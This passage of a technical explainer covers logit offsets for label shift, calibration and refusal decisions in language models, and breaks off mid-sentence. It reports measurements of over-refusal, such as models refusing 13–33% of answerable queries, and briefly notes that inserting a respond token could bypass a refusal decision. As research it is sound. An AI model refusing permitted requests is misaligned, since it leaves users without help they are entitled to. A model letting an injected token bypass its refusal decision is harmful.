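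Later tests were less encouraging. *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, 2020) tested the method on a large collection of texts with several kinds of classifier. The method improved both the estimated frequencies and the individual probabilities when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. With many classes, or without calibration, it often failed to converge and made both worse.

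Twenty years later, two of the method's inventors, Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), warned in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that it sometimes adjusts too far and can get stuck on an answer that puts every input in one class. Once the estimate for a class is exactly zero, step 2 multiplies that class's probabilities by zero on every later pass. However, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the likelihood is concave, so any local peak is also the highest one, and standard optimisation software can find it without EM.

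### Inverting the confusion matrix

The other leading method uses only the classifier's decisions. A confusion matrix records how often the classifier picks each class when the true class is known. For the bank's two-score classifier, it says that 80% of complaints and 10% of other messages get flagged. Under label shift these rates still hold after the outage, because the messages within each class are the same. If $q$ is the new share of complaints, the share of messages flagged must be

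$$0.8\,q + 0.1\,(1 - q).$$

The bank observes 38%. Solving for $q$ gives $0.28/0.7 = 0.40$.

There is one such equation for each of the $k$ classes the classifier can pick, and solving them means inverting the matrix. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true frequencies as data accumulate if label shift holds, the training data include examples of every class that now occurs, and the matrix is invertible. This holds even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated. The bank needs labelled old messages, preferably ones it held back from training, to measure the matrix.

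The matrix is not invertible if, for example, the classifier flags complaints and other messages at the same rate. The flagged share is then the same whatever the base rate, so it can't be used to estimate the base rate. If the matrix is close to non-invertible, small errors in the flagged share cause large errors in the estimate. If the classifier flags 50% of complaints and 40% of other messages, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 10 points. With rates of 80% and 10%, the same error moves it by only 1.4 points. Lipton and colleagues' error bound also grows without limit as the matrix approaches one that cannot be inverted. The bound is looser when a class is rare in the old data, even if the classifier is perfect.

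Sampling error can also produce impossible estimates. If the bank's classifier flags 8% of a batch, the equation gives a complaint rate of −3%. Alexandari and colleagues note that the standard remedy is to set negative values to zero.

EM generally gives better estimates when the probabilities are well calibrated. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that its mean squared error on artificial data and images could be 2 to 10 times lower than that of the confusion-matrix method, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute the difference to information that the confusion matrix discards, since it counts a borderline complaint the same as an obvious one.

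### Calibration before correction

Like the rule for balanced error, this correction assumes that the classifier's scores are true probabilities, and overconfidence makes the offset too small. If the bank's classifier produces log-odds twice the correct size, a message with a true old probability of 0.20 gets a score of 0.06, and adding 1.79 to its log-odds raises the score only to 0.27.

Halving the log-odds and then adding the offset gives the correct 0.60. Adding the offset before halving would halve the offset too and give 0.38.

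Miscalibration also distorts the estimate of the base rate. Garg and colleagues proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate, which EM is used to find, converges to the true frequencies if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. They define calibration strictly, requiring that among all inputs given the same full set of class probabilities, the classes occur in exactly those proportions. In a simple two-class example, they found that the error in the estimate was proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift, so calibration matters most when the base rate has changed a lot.

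The usual fix is temperature scaling, which fits the temperature $T$ on labelled data. This corrects overconfidence, but a single temperature cannot remove a systematic bias towards a particular class. Alexandari and colleagues measured this bias on CIFAR-10 by comparing the average predicted probability for each class with the class's true share. A substantial gap remained after temperature scaling.

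They propose bias-corrected temperature scaling, which adds one fitted number per class:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_y/T + b_y}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k/T + b_k}}.$$

Calibration chooses $T$ and the $b_y$ to maximise the likelihood of the held-out labels. Each $b_y$ is a fixed offset fitted to correct the classifier's bias under the old class frequencies. Adding the prior-ratio offset gives the final logit, $\ell_y/T + b_y + \log(\pi'_y/\pi_y)$. On handwritten digits, photographs and retinal images, EM after calibration outperformed confusion-matrix methods. EM does not require retraining the classifier, but calibration requires labels from the old setting.

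In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) simulated a miscalibrated classifier for two equally common classes, then cut one class to 10%. They had 1,000 labelled examples from before the change and 100 from after it, and measured the mean squared gap between the adjusted probabilities and the best ones obtainable from the classifier's scores. The error was 0.026 after correcting only for the base rate, 0.019 after recalibrating only on the old data, and 0.0034 after doing both. Recalibrating on only the 100 new examples gave the largest error, 0.051, because 100 examples are too few to learn a whole calibration curve, though they are enough to estimate one base rate.

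### Models with no training frequencies

All of this assumes that the old base rate, $\pi_y$, is known. A bank that trained its own classifier can get it by counting the training labels, but a bank that asks a language model whether each message is a complaint can't, because nobody trained the model on labelled messages from the bank.

Iqbal and colleagues replace it with an implicit prior, the model's average predicted distribution over unlabelled inputs. The bank runs the model on a sample of messages from before the outage and averages the probabilities of "complaint". Bhat and colleagues' effective prior for image classifiers is the same average taken over training inputs.

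The average prediction can be a better choice for EM than the true frequency, even when the true frequency is known. Suppose the model predicts "complaint" with an average probability of 20% on old messages, though only 10% are complaints. If the bank runs EM on another batch of old messages with $\pi$ set to the true 10%, the first pass returns 20%. The second pass then multiplies the odds of "complaint" by 2.25, although the share of complaints hasn't changed. With $\pi$ set to 20%, the first pass returns 20% and EM stops. Alexandari and colleagues proved that, given enough data and no shift, EM returns the old frequencies it started from if and only if they equal the average prediction.

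A model's scores can be wrong even when their average is correct. Suppose a model gives 20 of 100 messages a score of 0.42 and the other 80 a score of 0.02. The average is 0.10, and exactly 10 of the messages are complaints, so the implicit prior matches the true base rate. But 6 of the complaints are in the first group and 4 in the second, so the scores should have been 0.30 and 0.05. After the outage, the sixfold correction turns 0.42 and 0.02 into 0.81 and 0.11, when the correct scores are 0.72 and 0.24. For the larger group, the correction increases the error from 3 percentage points to 13.

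EM with an implicit prior is therefore not guaranteed to find the new base rate when the model is miscalibrated, however much data it gets. For this reason, Iqbal and colleagues tested the method on language-model classifiers, and they found a modest benefit where calibration was poor.

### When the inputs within a class change too

Label shift is a reasonable assumption for complaints after an outage, but it is harder to defend for harmful requests. Suppose a company uses a classifier to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, then opens the chatbot to a new group of users. Harmful requests rise from 10% to 40%, as complaints did at the bank, but the new users also word them differently, perhaps as fiction or homework questions.

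The exact correction now has an extra factor. The old odds that message $x$ is harmful must be multiplied by $6\,r(x)$, where

$$r(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x \mid \text{harmful})\,/\,P_{\text{old}}(x \mid \text{harmful})}{P_{\text{new}}(x \mid \text{harmless})\,/\,P_{\text{old}}(x \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

If harmless messages read as before, $r(x)$ is just how common this wording has become among harmful requests, relative to how common it was. A fixed offset supplies the 6 and leaves out $r(x)$. For a message with an old score of 0.20, the offset always gives 0.60, with these results:

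| $r(x)$ | Correct probability | Error with the offset | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

The offset still improves the estimate in the first three rows. The error in log-odds is $|\log r(x)|$ with the offset and $|\log 6 + \log r(x)|$ without it, so the offset helps whenever $r(x)$ is above $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41. It makes the estimate worse for wordings that harmful users have largely abandoned, because it raises the estimated probability of harmful intent for messages that are now mostly innocent.

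If harmless messages haven't changed, the remaining error makes even the corrected log-odds too low on average for harmful requests. This is because the average of $\log r(x)$ over the new harmful requests is the KL divergence of their new wording from the old, which is never negative. In practice the error could be larger, since a classifier's score for a kind of wording absent from its training data may be far from any true probability.

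Some changes in wording do no damage. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) shows that EM still finds the true frequencies if the inputs in both classes change but the ratio of each input's probabilities in the two classes stays the same, so that $r(x) = 1$ for every input. This could happen if the new users ask more about cooking in both harmful and harmless requests, and nothing else about the requests changes.

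A small fraction of inputs from an unrelated source has a limited effect on the maximum-likelihood estimate of the new data's base rate. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, bounded the resulting error by an amount that depends on the size of that fraction but not on what the unrelated inputs look like.

Large changes in how harmful requests are worded can ruin the estimate. Suppose the classifier used to flag 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the new wording cuts the first figure to 60%. If the share of harmful requests has quadrupled to 40%, the classifier now flags 30% of messages, and inverting the old confusion matrix gives a harmful share of 29%. If the new wording is so evasive that the classifier flags only 10% of harmful requests, it flags 10% of all messages, and the estimate is zero even though the true share is still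 40%. EM gives the same answers here because the classifier has only two scores.

Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, found a failure of this kind in real text. They trained classifiers on news articles that active learning software had chosen for people to label. The chosen articles were not typical of their classes, and EM did not improve the classifiers' probabilities. Molinari and colleagues attribute the failure to how the chosen articles were distributed rather than to the size of the change in class frequencies.

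The company can avoid the worst of these errors by labelling a random sample of new messages. With 200 labels, its estimate of the harmful share would usually fall within 7 percentage points of the true 40%, whatever the wording of the messages. This corrects the factor of 6 but not $r(x)$. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) proposes a weaker assumption that could remove part of $r(x)$. The distribution of inputs within a class may change overall, as long as it stays the same for each value of some further feature. In a medical example, the symptoms of a disease stay the same at each age while its frequency changes differently in each age group. If the further feature were the language of a message, the company would need a separate base rate for each language, and the offset would depend on the language of the prompt.

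## When a behaviour can be treated as a class

A classifier outputs one label for each input, but a language model can word a refusal in hundreds of ways. The offsets for rare classes and changed base rates carry over to a behaviour only if it works like a label. For that, a single token must determine whether the behaviour occurs, the rest of the answer must be consistent with that token, and which prompts warrant the behaviour must be a matter of fact.

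### Decision tokens

A decision token is a single token that determines which behaviour follows. Chat models that answer without reasoning first come close to having one for refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that such a model must choose whether to refuse before it writes its first word. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, reports that common refusals typically open with "I". Answers to harmless requests open in more varied ways, and the most likely opening, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26.

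An offset on "I" would change the refusal rate but also affect every helpful answer that opens with "I". A longer phrase is more specific but still imperfect. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of "I can't" to predict refusals by a small Llama model. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals, with an AUROC of 0.764. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases, but such a list can omit some.

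A developer can avoid the problem by training the model to produce a marker. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put a new "refuse" token before every refusal in the training data and a "respond" token before every other answer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trains models to output a refusal token in place of a written refusal, so there is no text that could contradict the token.

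Ordinary words can also work as decision tokens. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) found that in two small reasoning models, more than 90% of the reasoning steps that began with "Wait" reflected on earlier steps. But a token can accompany a behaviour without determining it. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering a model towards longer reasoning lowers the logit of the token that ends the reasoning. After experiments that rescaled this logit directly, the paper concluded that changes in the logit are a result of the model's planning, not the cause.

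Reasoning models are a harder case for refusals too. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generating five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. Whether a model refused varied much less among answers that shared a chain than among all answers to the same prompt, so the chain affects the outcome. For one prompt about identity theft, the model complied after a chain that opened with it "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, but refused in all 15 trials after a chain that opened with "someone is asking me". An offset on the first word of the final answer comes too late to affect a choice like this.

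One remedy is to make the decision earlier, as in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), which trains models to refuse harmful requests before they start reasoning. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, instead train a model to emit a warning token wherever harmful content appears or is about to appear. An offset on that token's logit acts at every position, so the theory for a single decision no longer applies.

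### Which prompts warrant a refusal

It is sometimes clear that a model should refuse. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) includes 128 questions whose supporting documents don't contain enough evidence for an answer, and both reviewers agreed that all 128 called for a refusal. Whether to refuse requests for medical advice or violent fiction is more open to dispute. People can also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Jain and colleagues debated among themselves how to classify responses that open with a disclaimer and then address the question, and decided to count them as answers.

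A model's error rate is undefined if there is no fact about which prompts warrant refusal. An operator can still aim for a target refusal rate, but balanced error and the severity of a mistake have no meaning until someone sets a policy on which refusals count as mistakes.

### Thresholds and offsets

Suppose a model chooses between a refuse token with probability $p$ and a respond token with probability $1-p$. An operator can set a threshold $T$ (unrelated to temperature) and have the software refuse whenever $p > T$. Taking log-odds of both sides, this condition is

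$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{1-T}{T} > 0.$$

The left side is the log-odds of refusing after adding an offset of

$$\delta = \ln\frac{1-T}{T}$$

to the refuse token's logit. If the software then picks the more likely token, it makes exactly the same decisions as the threshold. A threshold of 0.2 equals an offset of $\ln 4 = 1.39$, and a threshold of 0.1 equals one of 2.20. A threshold of 0.5 equals no offset at all.

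The equivalence fails if the software draws the token at random. For a prompt with $p = 0.12$, a threshold of 0.2 never produces a refusal, while an offset of 1.39 raises the chance of one to 35%. The equivalence also fails with more than two options. If the refuse token has probability 0.15 and two other tokens have 0.45 and 0.40, a threshold of 0.2 does not trigger a refusal, but an offset of 1.39 quadruples the refuse token's weight to 0.60, the highest of the three.

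### Current rate, warranted rate and costs

A model's actual refusal rate, the rate at which it should refuse and the seriousness of each kind of mistake are separate quantities, and each justifies a different offset. The first two differ in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, where the model refused 32.0% of 11,000 prompts. It failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. Together, these figures imply that about half the prompts were harmful and should have been refused.

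For example, a bank's assistant might start each answer with a refuse or respond token. Of every 1,000 requests, 20 are clear cases for refusal with a refusal probability of 0.90, 100 are borderline with a probability of 0.12, and the other 880 have a probability of almost zero. The assistant therefore refuses 30 requests per 1,000 on average, or 3%. We assume for now that these figures are also the true chances that a refusal is warranted.

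| What the bank knows | What it wants | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses 3% of requests, and staff can handle 5% | A refusal rate of 5% on the same requests | 1.18 |
| The share of requests that warrant refusal has risen from 3% to 5% | Correct probabilities for the new requests | 0.53 |
| A missed refusal costs four times as much as a false one | The lowest total cost | 1.39 |

The bank finds the first offset by trying different values on a sample of requests until the average refusal probability is 5%. The offset depends on how the probabilities are spread across requests, because refusals that are already nearly certain can't become much more likely.

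The second is the base-rate correction for label shift, $\ln\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.03/0.97} = 0.53$. It would raise the refusal rate to only 3.8% on the old requests, but the rate averages 5% on the new ones because the new mix contains more requests that warrant refusal.

The third follows from comparing expected costs. Answering costs $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$ on average and refusing costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$, so refusing is cheaper when $p$ exceeds

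$$T = \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Converting this threshold to an offset gives $\delta = \ln(c_{\text{miss}}/c_{\text{false}})$, which here is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. Balanced error is the special case in which the cost ratio equals the ratio of the class frequencies. For the bank, that ratio is 97 to 3, which gives an offset of 3.48.

If the base rate has changed and the costs are unequal, the bank should add the second and third offsets, for a total of 1.92. Adding the first as well makes no sense, because that offset sets the refusal rate regardless of the base rate or the costs.

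*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes explicitly stating the penalty for wrong answers in tests of factual knowledge. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds $t$. For $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, equivalent to an offset of 2.20 on a token that opens "I don't know". *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that most training methods that penalise errors build in a single level of risk tolerance. It instead trains models to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. A decision token would let the operator change the target without further training.

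The cost rule requires $p$ to be the probability that a refusal is warranted. A model's probability of refusing may differ from this, and may even be a poor predictor of how often the model refuses. Jain and colleagues compared their model's predicted refusal rates with its actual ones and found an expected calibration error of 0.27, which fell only to 0.23 after they softened the probabilities with a temperature of 2.

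### The smallest change that reaches a target rate

For a one-token decision, a single offset shared by all prompts reaches a target average rate with the least average KL divergence from the original model. This guarantee applies to the offset in the bank's first row and does not depend on which requests warrant refusal. The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising a quantity under a constraint.

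Prompt $x$ makes up a share $w_x$ of the mix, its refusal probability changes from $p_x$ to $q_x$, and the target rate is $r$.

1. The quantity to minimise is the average divergence, $\sum_x w_x\,\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,p_x)$, where
$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$
and the constraint is $\sum_x w_x q_x = r$.

2. Subtract a multiple $\delta$ of the constraint:
$$\sum_x w_x\,\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,p_x) - \delta\Big(\sum_x w_x q_x - r\Big).$$

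3. Differentiate with respect to each $q_x$ and set the result to zero. The weight $w_x$ cancels, leaving
$$\ln\frac{q_x}{1-q_x} = \ln\frac{p_x}{1-p_x} + \delta.$$

The new log-odds are the old ones plus $\delta$. Every prompt gets the same offset because there is only one constraint, and so only one multiplier. The divergence is convex in the $q_x$, so this stationary point is the minimum.

The last equation also shows why unequal offsets add more divergence than necessary. Slightly raising the refusal probability on a prompt adds divergence in proportion to how far the log-odds of refusal have already moved. If they had moved by 2 on one prompt and by 1 on another, the operator could shift a little refusal probability from the first to the second, keeping the same average refusal rate while staying closer to the original model.

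At the bank, the offset of 1.18 gives an average divergence of 0.013 per request. Suppose the bank instead always refused the 20 clear cases and 30 of the borderline ones, and always answered the rest. It would still refuse 5% of requests, but the average divergence would be 0.075, nearly six times as large. A threshold makes all-or-nothing decisions like these, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

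The result is an instance of an older principle in statistics. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied it to language models, with targets such as having half of all generated texts mention a female character. If $\phi$ is 1 for texts with the desired feature and 0 for others, the distribution closest to the original model that meets the target comes from multiplying each text's original probability by $e^{\lambda\phi}$ and rescaling. Any other distribution that meets the target is further from the original model, by exactly its divergence from this one.

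Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, extend the approach to safety requirements averaged over prompts, with one multiplier per requirement. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the same form to steer a model without retraining it. They maximise a reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence while keeping an average cost below a limit. If the reward is zero and every answer that isn't a refusal costs 1, their solution with multiplier $\lambda$ raises the log-odds of refusing by $\lambda/\beta$ on every prompt. They also prove that the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so a binary search on a small sample of prompts can find the right value.

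The result is exact for complete answers but only a heuristic when the software adjusts one token at a time, because the exact next-token probabilities depend on every possible continuation. A decision token removes this difficulty because an offset applied only there leaves the distribution of the text after each choice unchanged. The divergence between complete answers therefore equals the divergence at that token. If the text always matches the choice made at the token, the shared offset is also the smallest change to complete answers that reaches the target.

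The guarantee doesn't cover whether the model refuses the right prompts. The bank's offset of 1.18 produces 20 extra refusals per 1,000 requests. About 19 fall on borderline requests, only 12% of which warrant refusal, so fewer than 4 of the 20 are correct. The guarantee also holds only for the prompt mix on which the operator fitted the offset, and only if the operator controls decoding. A user who can insert the respond token at the end of a prompt or the start of an answer could bypass the refusal decision, and Jain and colleagues say that users of a hosted model should not have access to that token.

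### The refusal-token experiments

Jain and colleagues gave an early demonstration of control through a trained decision token. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on a general set of conversations plus about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline. In some runs they added about 1,000 borderline examples, which resemble these requests but should be answered.

The CoCoNot test has 1,000 queries that a model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. The queries to refuse fall into five categories: harmful, incomplete, indeterminate (too ambiguous to answer), unsupported (beyond the model's abilities), and "humanizing" (treating the model as a person). A larger Llama model classified each response as a refusal or not, and its labels matched human labels on about 91% of a sample of 150.

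The main experiments used thresholds, with offsets as an alternative. Varying the threshold on the refuse token changed the rates of correct and false refusals together, without retraining. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate refuse token for each category. The table gives some of their results. F1 combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of queries needing refusal that the model refused, and a perfect score is 1.

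| Setting | F1 | Humanizing queries refused | Indeterminate queries refused | Answerable queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refuse token, no borderline examples | 0.914 | 90.1% | 84.4% | 32.9% |
| One refuse token, with borderline examples | 0.940 | 87.8% | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| The same, threshold 0.1 | 0.938 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |
| Category tokens, with borderline examples | 0.935 | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
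| The same, threshold 0.1 on the humanizing and indeterminate tokens | 0.946 | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |

Lowering the threshold on the single token raised refusals in every category, but also raised false refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%, and F1 barely changed. Lowering the thresholds only on the tokens for the two categories that the model missed most often raised refusal rates in those categories with almost no extra false refusals. An offset of 4 on the same two tokens worked nearly as well, with an F1 of 0.943. Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test queries, so the gains are probably slightly overstated.

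Switching off one category's token mostly affected only that category, except with humanizing queries. A request for stock tips, for example, could also count as unsafe or unsupported, and the model often refused it with another category's token.

The text usually matched the token. After a refuse token, the judge counted 1,019 refusals and 29 answers, and after a respond token it counted 277 answers and 46 refusals. If the refusal rate after a respond token stays the same on prompts where an offset changes the token to respond, the model will still refuse about one in seven of them. Many of the 29 answers followed a disclaimer that the model has no opinions.

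The same leak appeared on XSTest, a separate set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Jain and colleagues switched off the refuse token, which is equivalent to an offset of minus infinity. The model trained with one refuse token still fully refused 63.5% of unsafe prompts, down from 90.5%, and 5.6% of safe ones, down from 16.4%.

### Why an offset cannot improve separation

A fixed offset adds the same number to every prompt's log-odds, so it never changes which of two prompts is more likely to get a refusal. If the model is more likely to refuse a harmless question about killing a computer process than a cleverly worded harmful request, that remains true under any offset. The AUROC of the refusal probability therefore stays the same, and the offset can only trade missed refusals against false ones.

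The trade-off between harmful answers and false refusals depends on the prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varied the threshold of a safety filter and found that the harmful prompts in AdvBench were rarely answered across a wide range of thresholds, while the share of unsafe XSTest prompts answered rose substantially as the threshold became more permissive. The paper also warns that the threshold with the best F1 may not best limit harmful answers at an acceptable rate of false refusals.

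Other ways of making a model refuse more often have a similar trade-off. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered models' internal activations along 11 directions, each derived from a different kind of refusal. The choice of direction affected how the models worded refusals, but steering along any of them increased both correct and false refusals.

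Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measured separation on factual questions with a "Refusal Index", the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. Across five models, instructions to be more or less cautious changed the refusal rate by 98% on average on their normalised scale, but the index by only 7%. Some changes in the index were larger, including a 42% rise for one model. A fixed offset at a decision token leaves the index unchanged because, unlike instructions, it can't change how questions rank by probability of refusal.

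Even when a behaviour can be switched on and off perfectly, deciding when to switch it remains a problem. Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, built a "safety bit" into a small Llama model to control whether it refuses. When they set the bit by hand, the model answered none of the safe prompts in XSTest at one setting and 95.2% at the other. When the model's own classifier set the bit, the model refused 99.5% of unsafe prompts but answered only 32.8% of safe ones.

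Improving the separation requires changing how the model scores different prompts. Jain and colleagues did this by training on borderline examples, which cut false refusals from 32.9% to 13.3% while lowering refusals of humanizing queries by only about two points. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, keep the model's weights frozen and train a one-token prefix, with as few as 4,096 parameters, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They report a better balance of safety and helpfulness across nine models.

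Context-dependent offsets can also reorder prompts. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) runs the model with and without a system prompt that strongly encourages refusal, and uses the difference between the two outputs to identify refusal tokens for each request. The adjustment can then vary between requests, but it requires a second run of the model.

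## How close a fixed offset comes to the best correction

Many behaviours have no decision token. Whether a solution is correct or a summary is short enough depends on the whole finished text. An operator can still give each finished text a score, called a reward, and look for offsets that raise the average reward. An exact formula gives the best offsets, but they change from one prefix to the next. Cohen and colleagues worked out how much of the benefit remains when the same list of offsets is used for every prefix.

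### The ideal offset

Let $r(Y)$ be the reward for a finished text $Y$, $p_0$ the original model's distribution over texts for a given prompt, and $q$ the adjusted one. The operator wants to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}[r(Y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

Without the second term, the best policy would always write the highest-scoring text. A larger $\tau$ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. This $\tau$ is unrelated to the strength parameter that Menon and colleagues use for rare classes.

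The solution takes two steps.

1. Define a new distribution over whole texts,
$$p^*(Y) = \frac{p_0(Y)\,e^{r(Y)/\tau}}{Z},$$
where $Z$ is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of $p^*$ gives $\tau\log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique best choice. It has the same exponential form as the smallest change that reaches a target refusal rate.

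2. The software picks tokens one at a time, so it needs next-token probabilities. After prefix $s$, the probability of token $y$ under $p^*$ is proportional to its original probability multiplied by
$$Z(s,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(Y)/\tau}\,\big|\,s, y\big],$$
the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over all the ways the original model might finish the text after writing $y$. In terms of logits, the ideal offset for the token is $\log Z(s,y)$.

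Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tau = 1$. If the original model goes on to give a correct answer with probability $g$ after writing a token, the token's ideal offset is $\ln(1 + 1.72\,g)$. This table compares stopping with continuing at two points in a maths solution:

| Prefix | Chance of a correct answer after stopping | Chance after continuing | Ideal offset for stopping, relative to continuing |
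|---|---|---|---|
| Solution half written | 0 | 0.6 | −0.71 |
| Solution complete | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.07 |

Continuing after a complete solution is slightly risky here because the model might replace a right answer with a wrong one. The ideal offset for the end-of-text token is therefore positive at this point but negative at the other, so no fixed offset can be right at both.

Calculating the ideal offsets exactly is impractical. It would mean averaging over every possible continuation, for every token in the vocabulary, at every step.

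### When one list of offsets is enough

A fixed list of offsets $\delta$ is exactly optimal if, for every token $y$ and every prefix $s$ that the model could reach,

$$\log Z(s,y) = \delta_y + c(s).$$

The term $c(s)$ can take any value, since only differences between offsets matter. A fixed offset can equal the best correction only if writing "Final" is better than writing "However" by the same amount on every prefix.

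A decision token meets this condition if the reward depends only on which behaviour follows and the software applies the offset only at that token's position. Cohen and colleagues expect the condition to hold roughly for formatting, stopping and verbosity, where the same tokens tend to help in many contexts. It fails for the content of an argument, since a digit that is right in one problem can be wrong in another.

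They also define an approximate version, with an error $\varepsilon$. At every reachable prefix, there must be some $c(s)$ for which

$$\sqrt{\sum_y \big(\log Z(s,y) - \delta_y - c(s)\big)^2} \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and texts are $T$ tokens long, the average reward with the fixed offsets exceeds the original model's by at least

$$\frac{V_0}{R}\left(1 - e^{-R/\tau}\right) - R\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{8}}.$$

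Here $V_0$ is the variance of the reward among the original model's answers to a single prompt, averaged over prompts. The first term is a lower bound on how much the ideal offsets would raise the reward. It depends on the variance because the ideal offsets make the better answers among those the model already gives more likely. If all its answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the offsets can't raise the reward for that prompt.

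The second term is an upper limit on the reward lost by using a fixed list. At each step, the error adds at most $\varepsilon^2/4$ to the KL divergence from the ideal model, so the total over the text is at most $T\varepsilon^2/4$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any set of texts under the two models then differ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{T/8}$. Multiplying this bound by $R$ gives the limit on lost reward.

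### How strict the bound is

Suppose a model solves 30% of maths problems, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, $\tau = 1$ and 512 tokens per answer. The variance $V_0$ is at most $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, so the first term is at most $0.21 \times 0.632 = 0.133$. The second term is $8\varepsilon$, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.017.

This requirement is strict. An error of 0.017 in one token's offset at a single reachable prefix is enough to reach the limit, though it changes that token's odds by less than 2%. If the error is the same size for all 128,256 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, each offset can be wrong by only about 0.00005. In the stopping example, the ideal offsets at the two prefixes differ by 0.78, so any fixed offset is wrong by at least 0.39 at one of them. This alone makes $\varepsilon$ at least 0.28, about 17 times the limit.

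Other settings do not help much. Using 2,048 tokens per answer halves the limit on $\varepsilon$. The variance of 0.21 is the best case, since it requires the model to have a 30% chance of solving each problem. If the model always solves the same 30% of problems and always fails the rest, $V_0$ is zero and the bound guarantees no gain. Raising $\tau$ makes the ideal offsets smaller and easier to match, but it shrinks the guaranteed gain in about the same proportion.

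Fixed offsets can still help when they don't meet this requirement, because the bound covers the worst case. It gives the same weight to an error on a token with a probability of one in a billion as to an equal error on a token with a probability of one half, although the first error would almost never affect the text.

The bound also depends on the scale of the reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that subtracting an answer's length in tokens, up to 2,048, from a correctness reward of 0 or 1 would widen the range of rewards to 2,049 and make the bound more than a thousand times worse. Dividing the length by 2,048 before subtracting it keeps the range at 2.

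### Estimating the offsets from sampled answers

Cohen and colleagues estimate a fixed list of offsets without any access to the model's weights:

1. Sample several answers to each training prompt from the original model, and score them.
2. Pick random positions in each answer. At each one, record the token and the probability that the model gave it.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, go through the picks where it appears and add up $e^{r/\tau}$ divided by the recorded probability. Then divide this sum by the total number of picks.

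The result, $\hat Z_y$, estimates the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ when token $y$ is inserted at a random position and the original model writes everything else. Dividing by the token's probability, a method called inverse propensity scoring, corrects for how often the model uses each token. For example, a token with probability 0.01 turns up in 1% of picks, so each appearance counts 100 times.

The offset is then

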